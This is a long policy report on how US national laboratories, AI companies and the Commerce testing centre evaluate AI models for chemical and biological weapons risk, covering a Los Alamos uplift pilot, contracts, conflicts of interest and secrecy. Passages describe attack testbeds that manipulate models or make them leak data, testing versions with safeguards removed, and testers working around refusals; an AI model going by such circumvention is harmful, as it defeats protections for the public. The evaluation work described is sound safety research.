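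Staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Forensic Science Center have experience both in identifying traces of a chemical in soil and in judging instructions for making it, which are different skills. *Forensic Science Center* (2023) describes their work on methods for safely handling chemical warfare agents and making small amounts of them. A chemist who has done this can tell whether a model has corrected a mistake or added one, including in practical details that a published paper leaves out. Testers need this knowledge to mark a classified exam or to follow up a vague answer in a red-teaming session.

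A company would find it hard to gain the same experience, because the treaty outlaws the production of chemical weapons and governments tightly restrict the exceptions for research. It can hire retired government chemists or ask academic ones to write questions about ordinary toxic compounds. That is enough for a public benchmark, but judging whether a model's advice on a real agent would work requires someone from Livermore, Edgewood or one of the few similar places. There is no public evidence that the Forensic Science Center has tested an AI model in this way.

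### Instruments and ethical review

The Los Alamos team used a high-end commercial mass spectrometer and prepared the DNA with a commercial kit. Many universities have comparable instruments, and a company without one could send its samples to a commercial laboratory.

Livermore lists two more unusual pieces of equipment: a device that can identify thousands of different microbes within 24 hours, and a platform of human tissue that shows, without animal testing, how the body might respond to a drug, toxin or chemical agent. These help doctors and officials respond to an attack. Researchers could use them in testing AI if they had to check whether a substance proposed by a model was as toxic as the model predicted, but marking an exam or running a trial with a proxy task does not require this check.

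The laboratory's Human Subjects Review Board, which protects research volunteers, also approved the Los Alamos team's plan before the team recruited anyone. The volunteers gave written consent and completed the training required to enter the laboratory. A technician then checked that the procedure worked with the supplied materials.

Universities have similar review boards, so the national laboratories have no special advantage over them here. Having a board may still distinguish the laboratories from a company that runs a trial on its own premises. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that the law may not require formal review of research without federal money, but they recommend it anyway because it makes the research more legitimate.

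### What the ten laboratories have published

The public record shows much less testing than the size of the taskforce might suggest.

| Laboratory | Published work on AI models for chemical or biological risk | Other relevant public work |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | The ChatGPT experiment | AI for energy and materials research |
| Lawrence Livermore | No test known | Security tests of AI models for the energy sector; use of AI to develop medicines |
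| Sandia | No test known | AI trained on classified data; AI for nuclear command systems |
| Oak Ridge | No test known | A centre for the security of AI systems |
| Pacific Northwest | No test known | Two named representatives on the taskforce |
| Argonne | No test known | Taskforce membership |
| Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Savannah River | Only taskforce membership documented | – |

**Lawrence Livermore** has the most relevant facilities and recently helped build a platform for testing AI models, but the platform tests their security for energy operations, not their chemical or biological risk. The Department's office for cybersecurity and energy security announced the platform, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, in April 2026. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, a utility or grid operator uploads a model it is considering and runs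 attacks on it. The platform measures how easily an attacker can manipulate the model or make it leak information, so the operator can compare models before choosing one.

Mjölnir tests whether an outsider can harm the model or its owner, whereas a weapons test has to establish whether the model can help its user harm other people. A model could withstand every attack in Mjölnir and still give good advice on making a toxin. Users also have to upload the model, which they cannot do if its developer keeps the weights private. Livermore could presumably add questions about chemistry and biology to such a platform, but it has not announced plans to do so.

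Livermore's other published AI work in biology mostly involves using models rather than testing them. In May 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences, to selected government partners. Livermore is combining it with its supercomputing to design and evaluate treatments for biological threats, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026). Scientists who use a model every day may well notice worrying abilities, but they would need a fixed set of questions and a comparison with other tools to measure those abilities.

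Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator and spoke about the Rosalind work, also contributed to *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on biological threats by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues. The report has sections on evaluating the risks of biological AI systems and on gaps in the oversight of general-purpose models. A Livermore expert is therefore helping to shape policy on such tests, although the laboratory has published none of its own.

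**Sandia** led the project to train a shared model on classified data. CSIS reports that Sandia's researchers are also developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. In July 2026 the Energy Department put Sandia and Los Alamos in charge of 13 Genesis Mission projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

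**Oak Ridge**, in Tennessee, has a Center for AI Security Research. Its director told GovCIO Media, in *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues*, that nobody else was systematically studying the problems it works on. The centre concentrates on cybersecurity, including how attackers might exploit AI systems, rather than on what a chatbot could teach someone planning a chemical or biological attack.

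**Pacific Northwest**, in Washington state, chose Jessica Baweja and Nathan Hodas to represent it on the taskforce. Baweja is a research psychologist who leads the laboratory's work on AI literacy, and Hodas leads its investment in generative AI. Their backgrounds suit questions about how people use models and how models behave. The laboratory would presumably need other staff to judge a model's knowledge of chemistry. It has not published any model evaluations.

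The Department of Energy documents that **Argonne** and the four laboratories in the last row of the table are members of the taskforce, but it documents no particular contribution from them.

The record is just as thin for biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures, to help scientists design new proteins and other biological molecules. They raise a different problem from chatbots, because they might help an expert design something that does not exist in nature, while a novice may be unable to use them at all. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute was still asking outsiders how to assess the safety of chemical and biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied with *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024).

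RAND has since tested whether chatbots can make these tools easier to use. It first checked whether AI agents built on seven frontier language models could each choose a suitable tool for a given biological task. If an agent can choose and run the tool, the user needs less expertise. The national laboratories seem well suited to this work because they have computational biologists and large computers and are building their own biological models, but none appears to have published such a study.

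Money may explain part of this. In 2012 Livermore and Los Alamos did more than three-quarters of their BSL-2 and BSL-3 research for outside customers, such as Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and private companies. NNSA approved the projects but did not coordinate biological facilities across its sites. Biologists at these laboratories usually need an outside customer to fund their work, unless the laboratory pays for it, as Los Alamos did for the ChatGPT study. The announcement that founded the taskforce included no budget. The laboratories may also have run secret tests for the government, which would not appear in the public record.

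### Why there is so little chemistry

Almost every official document on AI testing, from Biden's 2023 order to the TRAINS announcement, mentions chemical weapons alongside biological ones. But the one published study by a national laboratory was about biology, and AI companies also publish much more about biological risk than about chemical risk.

The most important reason for focusing on biological risk is the scale of the possible harm. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so an attacker has to make or steal all of it, while some organisms can spread from person to person. Anthropic made biological weapons a major early focus of its evaluations and safeguards because of their potential consequences. Meta's safety framework reflects a similar judgement. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the framework's two categories of catastrophe. One covers medium-impact chemical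 and biological weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and the other covers high-impact weapons but mentions only biological ones. Meta's tests cover both chemical and biological risk but concentrate on biological agents.

Testers also have fewer ready-made tools for chemistry than for biology. The WMDP benchmark has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Amazon added a test of troubleshooting in virology but had no equivalent for chemistry. Specialists did collect images of chemicals to check whether the model would answer safe questions and refuse dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had to adapt a scheme for classifying biological threats because it did not cover chemistry. The paper then relied on multiple-choice benchmarks,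 including 675 questions on toxicity and chemical safety.

The difference between biological and chemical testing is clearest when one developer does both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases its conclusion about biological weapons on written tests of knowledge, tasks for AI agents, refusals, an uplift trial with people and an outside assessment. For chemical weapons, it uses the WMDP chemistry questions and acknowledges that a high score does not prove that a model could help anyone make a weapon. The newer DualChem benchmark adds to the written tests but does not test people in a laboratory.

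A bench trial in chemistry would be harder to run safely than one in biology. A beginner's mistake with harmless gut bacteria usually leaves an empty dish, but confusing two bottles in a chemistry laboratory may produce a toxic gas or a fire. Romero-Severson and colleagues would reject as unsafe any procedure whose ingredients were harmless separately but dangerous together, even if the instructions never told anyone to combine them. Researchers could probably find a safe chemical task, but a very safe one might have little in common with making a weapon.

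The Los Alamos project grew out of OpenAI's written test in biology. Four scientists from the laboratory's theoretical biology and biochemistry groups and its national security offices published the result. The comparable expertise in chemical weapons is at Livermore, where the Forensic Science Center works on some of the most closely guarded substances in the country. If its chemists have tested an AI model, they would have had good reason to keep the questions secret.

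## On what terms do AI companies and the laboratories work together?

AI companies and the national laboratories work together in three ways. They carry out joint studies, such as the Los Alamos experiment with ChatGPT. Companies supply models that laboratory scientists use for their own research. Companies also let the government test their models under agreements with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and laboratory staff can take part in those tests. The parties have described these arrangements mostly in announcements, which seldom include prices or legal obligations.

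| | Joint study (Los Alamos and OpenAI) | Supply of models (Venado supercomputer, Genesis Mission) | Testing through Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Los Alamos | No published price for Venado; public money and company contributions for Genesis | Each department covers its own costs; companies' share not stated |
| What the company supplies | Access to ChatGPT and technical advice | Models, computing credits, expertise and some money | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards |
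| What the government side supplies | Scientists, volunteers and a wet lab | Supercomputers, data and scientists | Testers and classified systems |
| Who sees the results | Everyone, through a published paper | The laboratories; companies get some feedback | Commerce's centre and the company; other agencies' testers may take part |
| What is binding | No published contract | No published contract for Venado; Genesis memoranda leave projects to later agreements | Companies take part voluntarily |

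### Joint studies

Los Alamos funded the work by Romero-Severson and colleagues through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme and a national security fellowship that Romero-Severson held. OpenAI gave the team access to both versions of ChatGPT that it tried. The team thanks two OpenAI employees for technical help, but no one from the company is an author. The four scientists declare no other financial, personal or professional conflicts of interest.

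Laboratory Directed Research and Development is the part of a national laboratory's budget that its own managers can spend on research they choose from scientists' proposals. The laboratory raises the money by adding a small percentage to the cost of the work it does for the government and other customers. The Department of Energy oversees the programme as a whole. Its purpose is to let laboratories try ideas that no sponsor has yet requested. The ChatGPT experiment fits that description, since biological weapons are not one of NNSA's four missions. No company provided the money, most of which starts out as federal funding for other work.

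Companies and laboratories usually work together under one of a few standard contracts. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, both sides contribute staff, equipment or materials. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company. The partners agree in advance who will own any inventions, and they can keep new data confidential for up to five years. In a strategic partnership project, the company pays the full cost of the work and normally receives the results. The Department does not let laboratories use these projects to compete directly with private firms, which might rule out routine trials that others can already run.

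The type of contract would affect the laboratory's role in a test of an AI model and could affect who sees the results. If a developer wanted Livermore chemists to check what information its model could give about toxic compounds, a CRADA would make Livermore a partner with its own interest in the question, and Livermore could negotiate the right to publish after a delay. In a strategic partnership project, Livermore would be working to the developer's order, and the developer might be the only one to see the report.

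Los Alamos and OpenAI have not said which contract they used for the ChatGPT study. The laboratory provided the people and the money, and OpenAI provided software and advice. This would fit equally well with a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or an informal arrangement in which OpenAI gave the researchers accounts and answered their questions. It is also not known whether OpenAI had the right to read the paper before publication, which companies often ask for in joint research.

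In January 2025, probably before the final trial had taken place, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) called the collaboration successful and described it as work to assess the risk of the most advanced models being used to create biological weapons. The company also expected the relationship to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. No second joint study of this kind has appeared.

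### Models for the laboratories' own research

That January 2025 announcement was mainly about a different agreement, under which OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it and use the model for work on basic science, medicine, energy, cybersecurity, the detection of biological and cyber threats, and nuclear security.

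Soon after the agreement, the Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research* reported that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to Venado and the models on it. OpenAI had written only that the national laboratories host about 15,000 scientists, and had not promised that all of them could use Venado. The number of users must be much smaller if only three of the 17 laboratories share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) also said it would move Venado to a classified network, which people without a clearance cannot use.

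By the end of August, Venado was on that network and running o3, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced during a visit by OpenAI's chief product officer. The laboratory planned to use the machine for, among other things, studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". It did not explain the quoted phrase, which could mean testing the model's own safeguards or using the model to help design defences against something else.

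If the laboratories are testing the model, they have a copy on a closed system, which is one of the things a classified evaluation requires. But a company that supplies a model for research may have no reason to remove its safeguards, and a tester who wants to know what the model could tell an attacker would prefer a version without them. Any test on Venado would also have come too late to affect o3's release, because the model had already been on public sale for months.

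Los Alamos supplies the computer, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and OpenAI supplies the model. Neither has published a price. Because the work is classified, OpenAI presumably learns about it mainly through its employees with security clearances, who review selected uses and advise on safety under the agreement. The company does get feedback from unclassified work, including a session it helped run in which more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured comments on the answers. OpenAI wanted to use the comments in developing future models, and such experts would be expensive to hire.

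In December 2025, the Department of Energy extended these ties to much of the AI industry as part of the Genesis Mission. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the organizations that signed memoranda of understanding, along with chip makers, cloud companies and others. Some signatories already had projects with the Department or its laboratories, while others had only expressed interest.

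These memoranda settle very little. *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes OpenAI's as a way to share information and coordinate, with particular projects left to later agreements. OpenAI's example of a possible project was fusion energy. It mentioned biological testing only as past work with Los Alamos, which it described as developing ways to study how scientists can use AI systems safely in the laboratory. The Los Alamos team's paper, dated three days before OpenAI's post, was about whether ChatGPT could make beginners competent enough to be dangerous. OpenAI did not mention that the experiment dealt with misuse by amateurs.

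The money for AI at the laboratories comes from both the government and the companies:

- Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million to build AI models with industry, according to CSIS.
- The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million for Genesis work, partly under the same law.
- In March 2026 the Department offered another $293 million to teams applying AI to 26 scientific and technical problems, as reported by Edwards (2026), in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*.
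- In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies and other partners had committed more than $800 million in support, including access to models, computing credits, expertise and direct funding.

The July announcement did not break down the $800 million, so the share in cash is unclear. Computing credits and access to models cost a company less than their list price, but a laboratory that builds its work around them may find it hard to do without them later. The consortium that receives this support includes all 17 national laboratories and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. An intermediary called TechWerx administers it, according to the Department of Energy.

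In some cases the government is an ordinary customer. According to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*, NNSA awarded Amazon Web Services (AWS) $10 million to try out AI in a classified cloud. This was part of a $30 million contract that runs until 2027 and draws on NNSA's weapons budget. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had worked with AWS to set up a cloud for secret information, including nuclear weapons data. NNSA presented this cloud as a modernisation of its computing, though a classified cloud could be useful for testing commercial models.

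### Testing agreements

Companies that want the government to test a model deal with the Commerce Department. On 29 August 2024, a week after Commerce and Energy finished signing their own agreement, Commerce's AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and the partners would study how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

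The institute had become CAISI when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but does not give the number that concerned chemical or biological weapons.

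Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, testers may mistake a model's refusal for ignorance, or lose time trying to get around it, as some students did in OpenAI's test of GPT-4. These versions are also more dangerous if stolen, so a developer has to trust the testers' security. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, which helps protect the model and the test questions.

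Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in these tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which included ten national laboratories when it was founded. So a Los Alamos biologist could help test an unreleased Google model even if Los Alamos had no testing agreement with Google. Commerce would pass any suggestions to Google, and the biologist would probably need permission to publish anything. NIST does not name any laboratory whose staff have taken part in these tests.

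The centre can suggest changes to a model but cannot order them. NIST describes the purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements". A company can presumably leave the arrangement.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no penalties and does not oblige companies to publish the audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). It is unclear whether a national laboratory could serve as one of the auditors.

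NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear risk went further than any of these agreements and produced a safeguard that the company uses. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported in November 2024 that the two were testing whether Anthropic's model Claude would give away sensitive nuclear information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that separated harmless nuclear conversations from worrying ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, NNSA supplied a list of warning signs. The partners also wrote more than 300 test prompts, and NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts on them. Anthropic then used the classifier on real conversations and offered to share the method with other developers. The method would be hard to repeat in biology. NNSA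 could write its list because it holds most of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons, much of it secret since the 1940s. No agency has a similar position in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, and students and vaccine researchers ask many of the questions that an attacker would ask. FedScoop notes that even the nuclear classifier can flag harmless conversations, and the same error rate in biology would inconvenience far more people.

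### Can a laboratory judge a model it also uses?

When Los Alamos published its study in December 2025, it was already running OpenAI's o3 on Venado, and it had reported that scientists across the national laboratories used OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes. This is a reason to doubt that the laboratory judges those models independently. A scientist who found one dangerous might worry about upsetting a supplier that colleagues rely on. This could affect the research even if nobody falsified a result, because managers could choose an easier question, postpone a paper or decide not to run the next trial.

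The two relationships also involved the same Los Alamos office, the National Security AI Office. Nick Generous, one of the study's four authors, works there. He helped conceive the experiment and obtained its funding. Jason Pruet, the office's director, had spoken for the laboratory when it welcomed the Venado agreement. The office therefore had an interest in both projects, though this is not evidence that anyone slanted the results.

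The paper does not seem written to favour OpenAI, because it reports both the red-button problem and the time that participants lost to o1's long answers. It is not obvious which result OpenAI would have preferred, since a large uplift would have shown that the model was both capable and dangerous. But with only ten participants, the study could not have led to a verdict that hurt the company. A laboratory's independence would face a harder test if a large trial suggested that OpenAI should delay a release.

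The best reply to the objection is that OpenAI did not pay for the study, so Los Alamos could choose the question, stop the work or publish bad news without losing a fee. But the laboratory depends on OpenAI more for access to models than for money, and the study relied on that access too. Self-funding also becomes difficult for trials large enough to give meaningful results. The laboratory's discretionary fund has to support every field and might not cover regular trials as large as Active Site's. If a company paid instead, the reply would no longer hold.

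The authors also disclosed what OpenAI had given them, so readers can take it into account. Their statement covers the study and the authors, but omits that their employer, Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer. Los Alamos had publicised that agreement twice, and conflict statements in scientific papers usually cover the authors rather than the institution. Still, somebody who read only the paper would miss the closest tie between the laboratory and the company, which one more sentence would have disclosed.

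A third reply is that the government does not rely on the laboratories' own studies, because Commerce tests the same companies' models separately. This is the strongest protection. Commerce's centre negotiates with five developers, so no single one can cut off its work, and it can bring in testers from agencies that do not use a given company's products. But all five companies also signed Genesis memoranda with Energy, so any laboratory evaluator on these tests works for a department with a stake in good relations with the developer. Commerce has a stake too, because its secretary made the centre the industry's main point of contact in the government, and the centre needs the companies' consent to see their models.

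Events at other agencies in 2026 show how dependence on a supplier can affect how the government treats it. In late February, Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use them for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human approval. Poulson, in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, reports that Anthropic regained its status as a federal contractor in June. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, summarising a New York Times report, the National Security Agency wanted Anthropic's model because it ran on older chips, and the agency did not have enough of the newest ones to run current models from OpenAI and others. The contract then under negotiation reportedly left out the "any lawful use" terms behind the dispute. The government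 gave way on terms of use rather than on a test result, but a laboratory that could not do without a company's model would be under similar pressure.

The dispute over who could use Claude does not seem to have stopped the government from testing it, which offers some support for treating supply and testing separately. In May, while the ban was apparently still in force, the centre described its testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as renegotiated, not ended. It is not known what happened to NNSA's nuclear work with Anthropic during those months.

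The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more formal separation for the cyber tests that Trump ordered in June. It objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres would do the assessment and the agencies would make the final decision. These centres work under long-term government contracts, and their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding and have no stake in the result. The paper acknowledges that this would take more time and resources, but argues that the extra burden is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

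The centres it names work mainly for the Defense Department. Most of the national laboratories have the same legal status, but the argument applies less well to them. They can sign CRADAs with AI companies and accept them as paying customers, and through the Genesis Mission they also receive the companies' models, credits and possibly cash. An Energy Department laboratory would have to limit some of these ties before it could claim the independence the proposal requires.

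Cutting all the ties could weaken the tests, because scientists who use a model every day learn how to get good answers from it, and testers without that skill may underestimate what an attacker could do. Less drastic precautions would remove much of the worry. A laboratory could list its supply agreements in every paper about a supplier's model, register its plan before a trial begins, as Active Site did, and give the work to staff outside the office that manages the supplier. It could also test only models from companies that do not supply it, though there have been few leading American developers left to choose from since December 2025.

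## How much of the laboratories' work becomes public?

Los Alamos published a paper on its joint experiment with OpenAI, the only test of an AI model for chemical or biological risk that a national laboratory is known to have published. The paper allows outsiders to question how close the laboratory is to the company. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which can call on laboratory staff, had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Only a handful are public, and NIST does not name any laboratory in its summaries of them.

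### From announcement to paper

Los Alamos and OpenAI announced the study on 10 July 2024, and both expected it to advance research on biosecurity testing. Neither promised to publish the results or gave a date for them.

For the next year, outsiders knew little more than the plan. In late 2024, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues wrote in the *Nature* article *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that Los Alamos had been assessing since July how GPT-4o could help people with the three kinds of task listed in OpenAI's announcement. The experiment that Los Alamos eventually reported used a different model and a single procedure. Readers could not tell whether the article described early trials or repeated the announcement.

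Los Alamos National Laboratory first described its findings on 2 July 2025, in a short item in its science newsletter. It wrote that they "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" in complex biological experiments, for beneficial or harmful purposes. The laboratory named the funding programme and the ethics board that had approved the work, but not the model or the number of participants. It also did not mention that half of the volunteers had worked without ChatGPT. A reader would naturally assume that the laboratory had measured an improvement.

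The paper, which came out five months later, supports a much weaker claim. It reports a pilot with ten people, too few for statistically significant results, in which the ChatGPT group finished ahead by one person. The newsletter's word "ways" could refer to what observers saw rather than to a measured gain. But their most specific observations were of ChatGPT holding beginners back, such as by inventing a red button and giving answers that took too long to read. The newsletter warned that chatbots may give problematic information, but mentioned neither example.

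Romero-Severson and colleagues released the paper as a preprint, before other scientists had reviewed it. Reviewers would probably have asked them to fix the mismatch between the text and the table on second attempts, and to report which participants received help from experts. No journal appears to have published the paper in the year since, and Los Alamos has not announced a follow-up. Journals can take more than a year, so the lack of a journal version is weak evidence about the paper's quality.

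Los Alamos published the paper seventeen months after the announcement, but planning and running the experiment took up most of that time. The paper came out about five months after the laboratory had described the bench work as finished. Active Site, the non-profit that tested 153 beginners in the summer of 2025, took about as long to publish *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

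The more important difference is that Active Site registered its plan before the trial, so anyone can check whether the team changed its main measure after seeing the results. Los Alamos is not publicly known to have registered a plan. Its announcement is a rough substitute, because it lets readers see that the team switched models and left out the experts.

### What the government publishes

The laboratories' other work on AI models would most likely surface through the Commerce Department's centre. By autumn 2026 its full name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Six published evaluations are known, including one from after May 2026:

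| Time of evaluation | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 (two reports) | Two models, tested jointly with Britain's AI Safety Institute | Tests before release |
| September 2025 | Three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek | Performance, cost, security and adoption |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI | General capability |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability and cost |
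| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, tested jointly with Britain | Cyber capabilities |

The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported in May 2026 that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations. Five reports have been published, which is at most one for every eight evaluations. This ratio is rough because the centre has not explained how it counts evaluations. Testing one model for both cyber and biological risk might count as one evaluation or two.

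Since 2024, every published report on this list has been about a Chinese model, and their findings are similar. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on all four subjects in the table. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated that model the most capable from China at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest models with strong cyber skills.

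One innocent explanation for this pattern is that these developers let anyone download their models, so the centre can test them without an agreement and publish without exposing a partner's secrets. Reports that foreign rivals are lagging also suit an administration that wants American dominance in AI. The public has seen no federal results since 2024 for the models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI submit under their agreements. A Los Alamos biologist or a Livermore chemist would be most useful in testing those models.

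Even this limited publishing seems to have stopped. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre no longer made its reports public, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead officials to change or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

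A shortage of staff might also explain the lack of published reports. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. An office this short of money and staff might stop publishing simply because reports take work, and outsiders could not tell this from suppression.

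On 24 November 2026 the centre published a draft guide to measuring uplift, which concerns the laboratories. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February. It covers methods and does not report on any model, but Romero-Severson and colleagues had complained that uplift was poorly defined, and agreed methods would make it easier to compare results between laboratories.

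No system card, the safety report that a developer issues with a model, is known to credit a chemical or biological result to a national laboratory. This is only weak evidence that the laboratories were not involved, because a developer would probably credit the government centre that arranged a test, even if a Livermore chemist had marked the answers.

Even less is public about the testing framework that followed Trump's June 2026 order. The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August, but by September had neither released it nor indicated when it might, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center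 for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House urging it to publish the framework.

That had apparently not happened by late November. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still objecting that the public had no definition of a "covered frontier model". The framework covers only cyber capabilities, so its secrecy probably hides little about chemical or biological tests. But it would be the most recent precedent if the government set up a similar process for biology.

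### Why keep the tests secret?

Publishing the test questions can be dangerous. If a Livermore chemist wrote an exam about a real chemical agent, with an answer key explaining which common mistakes ruin a batch, anyone who read it would learn which mistakes to avoid. The scores could also help an attacker if they revealed which model gave the best advice.

Biologists have the same difficulty when they publish their own AI models and data. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 told the National Science Foundation to bring research institutions and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary practices for biological models, datasets and methods that could help someone cause harm.

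Even tests that contain no dangerous information lose their value once they leak into a model's training data, because a high score no longer shows that the model can solve new problems of the same kind.

AI companies also want to keep some information secret. A detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans to competitors or an unfixed weakness to attackers. A centre that published against a developer's wishes might not receive that developer's next model.

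These are good reasons to withhold questions, answers and some facts about unreleased models, but much weaker reasons to withhold how many evaluations dealt with chemical or biological weapons, which laboratories took part, or whether the testers compared the model with the internet. An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from learning, for example, that six Livermore chemists had spent a week testing a model. A company might still object if an announcement made people assume that its model was dangerous, but the centre could avoid that by publishing totals for the year.

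The Los Alamos experiment needed little secrecy, because the task was harmless and the model was already commercially available. Many trials with proxy tasks would be just as safe to publish. The case for secrecy is much stronger for classified evaluations that use real weapons information.

### What secrecy costs

The first drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can catch mistakes. The paper lists every participant's result for each day, so anyone can work out that the gap between the two Los Alamos groups might easily be due to chance. If the study had been classified, officials might have received only a sentence like the one in the newsletter, without learning that the evidence came from ten people.

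Cleared scientists from another agency or an allied government could review classified work. Countries have already tested models together, as the United States and Britain did for two joint reports in 2024. But these reviewers would also work for governments, which might want to stay on good terms with the same companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety have enormous public consequences and that officials should explain them in public.

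Secrecy also slows down other researchers. Los Alamos chose a task that turned out too easy, while Active Site chose one so hard that hardly anyone finished it. If either team had published earlier, the other might have chosen better. The harm was probably small here, because the trials took place within months of each other, but it would grow if laboratories ran classified trials for years and repeated each other's mistakes.

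The Los Alamos paper had a visible effect within about ten weeks of publication. The University of Virginia researcher who wrote *Press the Red Button, Dave* called it one of the rare public attempts to measure bench skill and announced that he was assembling a small team to run such studies himself. He concluded from the paper, as he could not have from the newsletter, that trials should be larger, record more than success or failure, and look for new kinds of error introduced by AI.

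Secrecy can also cause suspicion abroad, which the 2024 memorandum had told the agencies to guard against. The risk is greater for biology than for chemistry, because the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, while the chemical treaty has the OPCW. A foreign government that heard of secret biological tests at an American nuclear weapons laboratory would have little besides the American government's word to judge them by. It might conclude that the Americans were developing weapons, or use the tests as an excuse for its own programme.

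Publishing the questions would not reassure anyone and might help attackers. It would be more useful to announce that the tests exist, explain their defensive purpose and say who reviews them. If the agencies wrote the roadmap that the memorandum required, foreign governments have not been able to see it.

### Two ways to publish part of a test

Two projects from the autumn of 2026 were made partly public. One is DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the Commerce centre. The partners had announced their research agreement, a CRADA, in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

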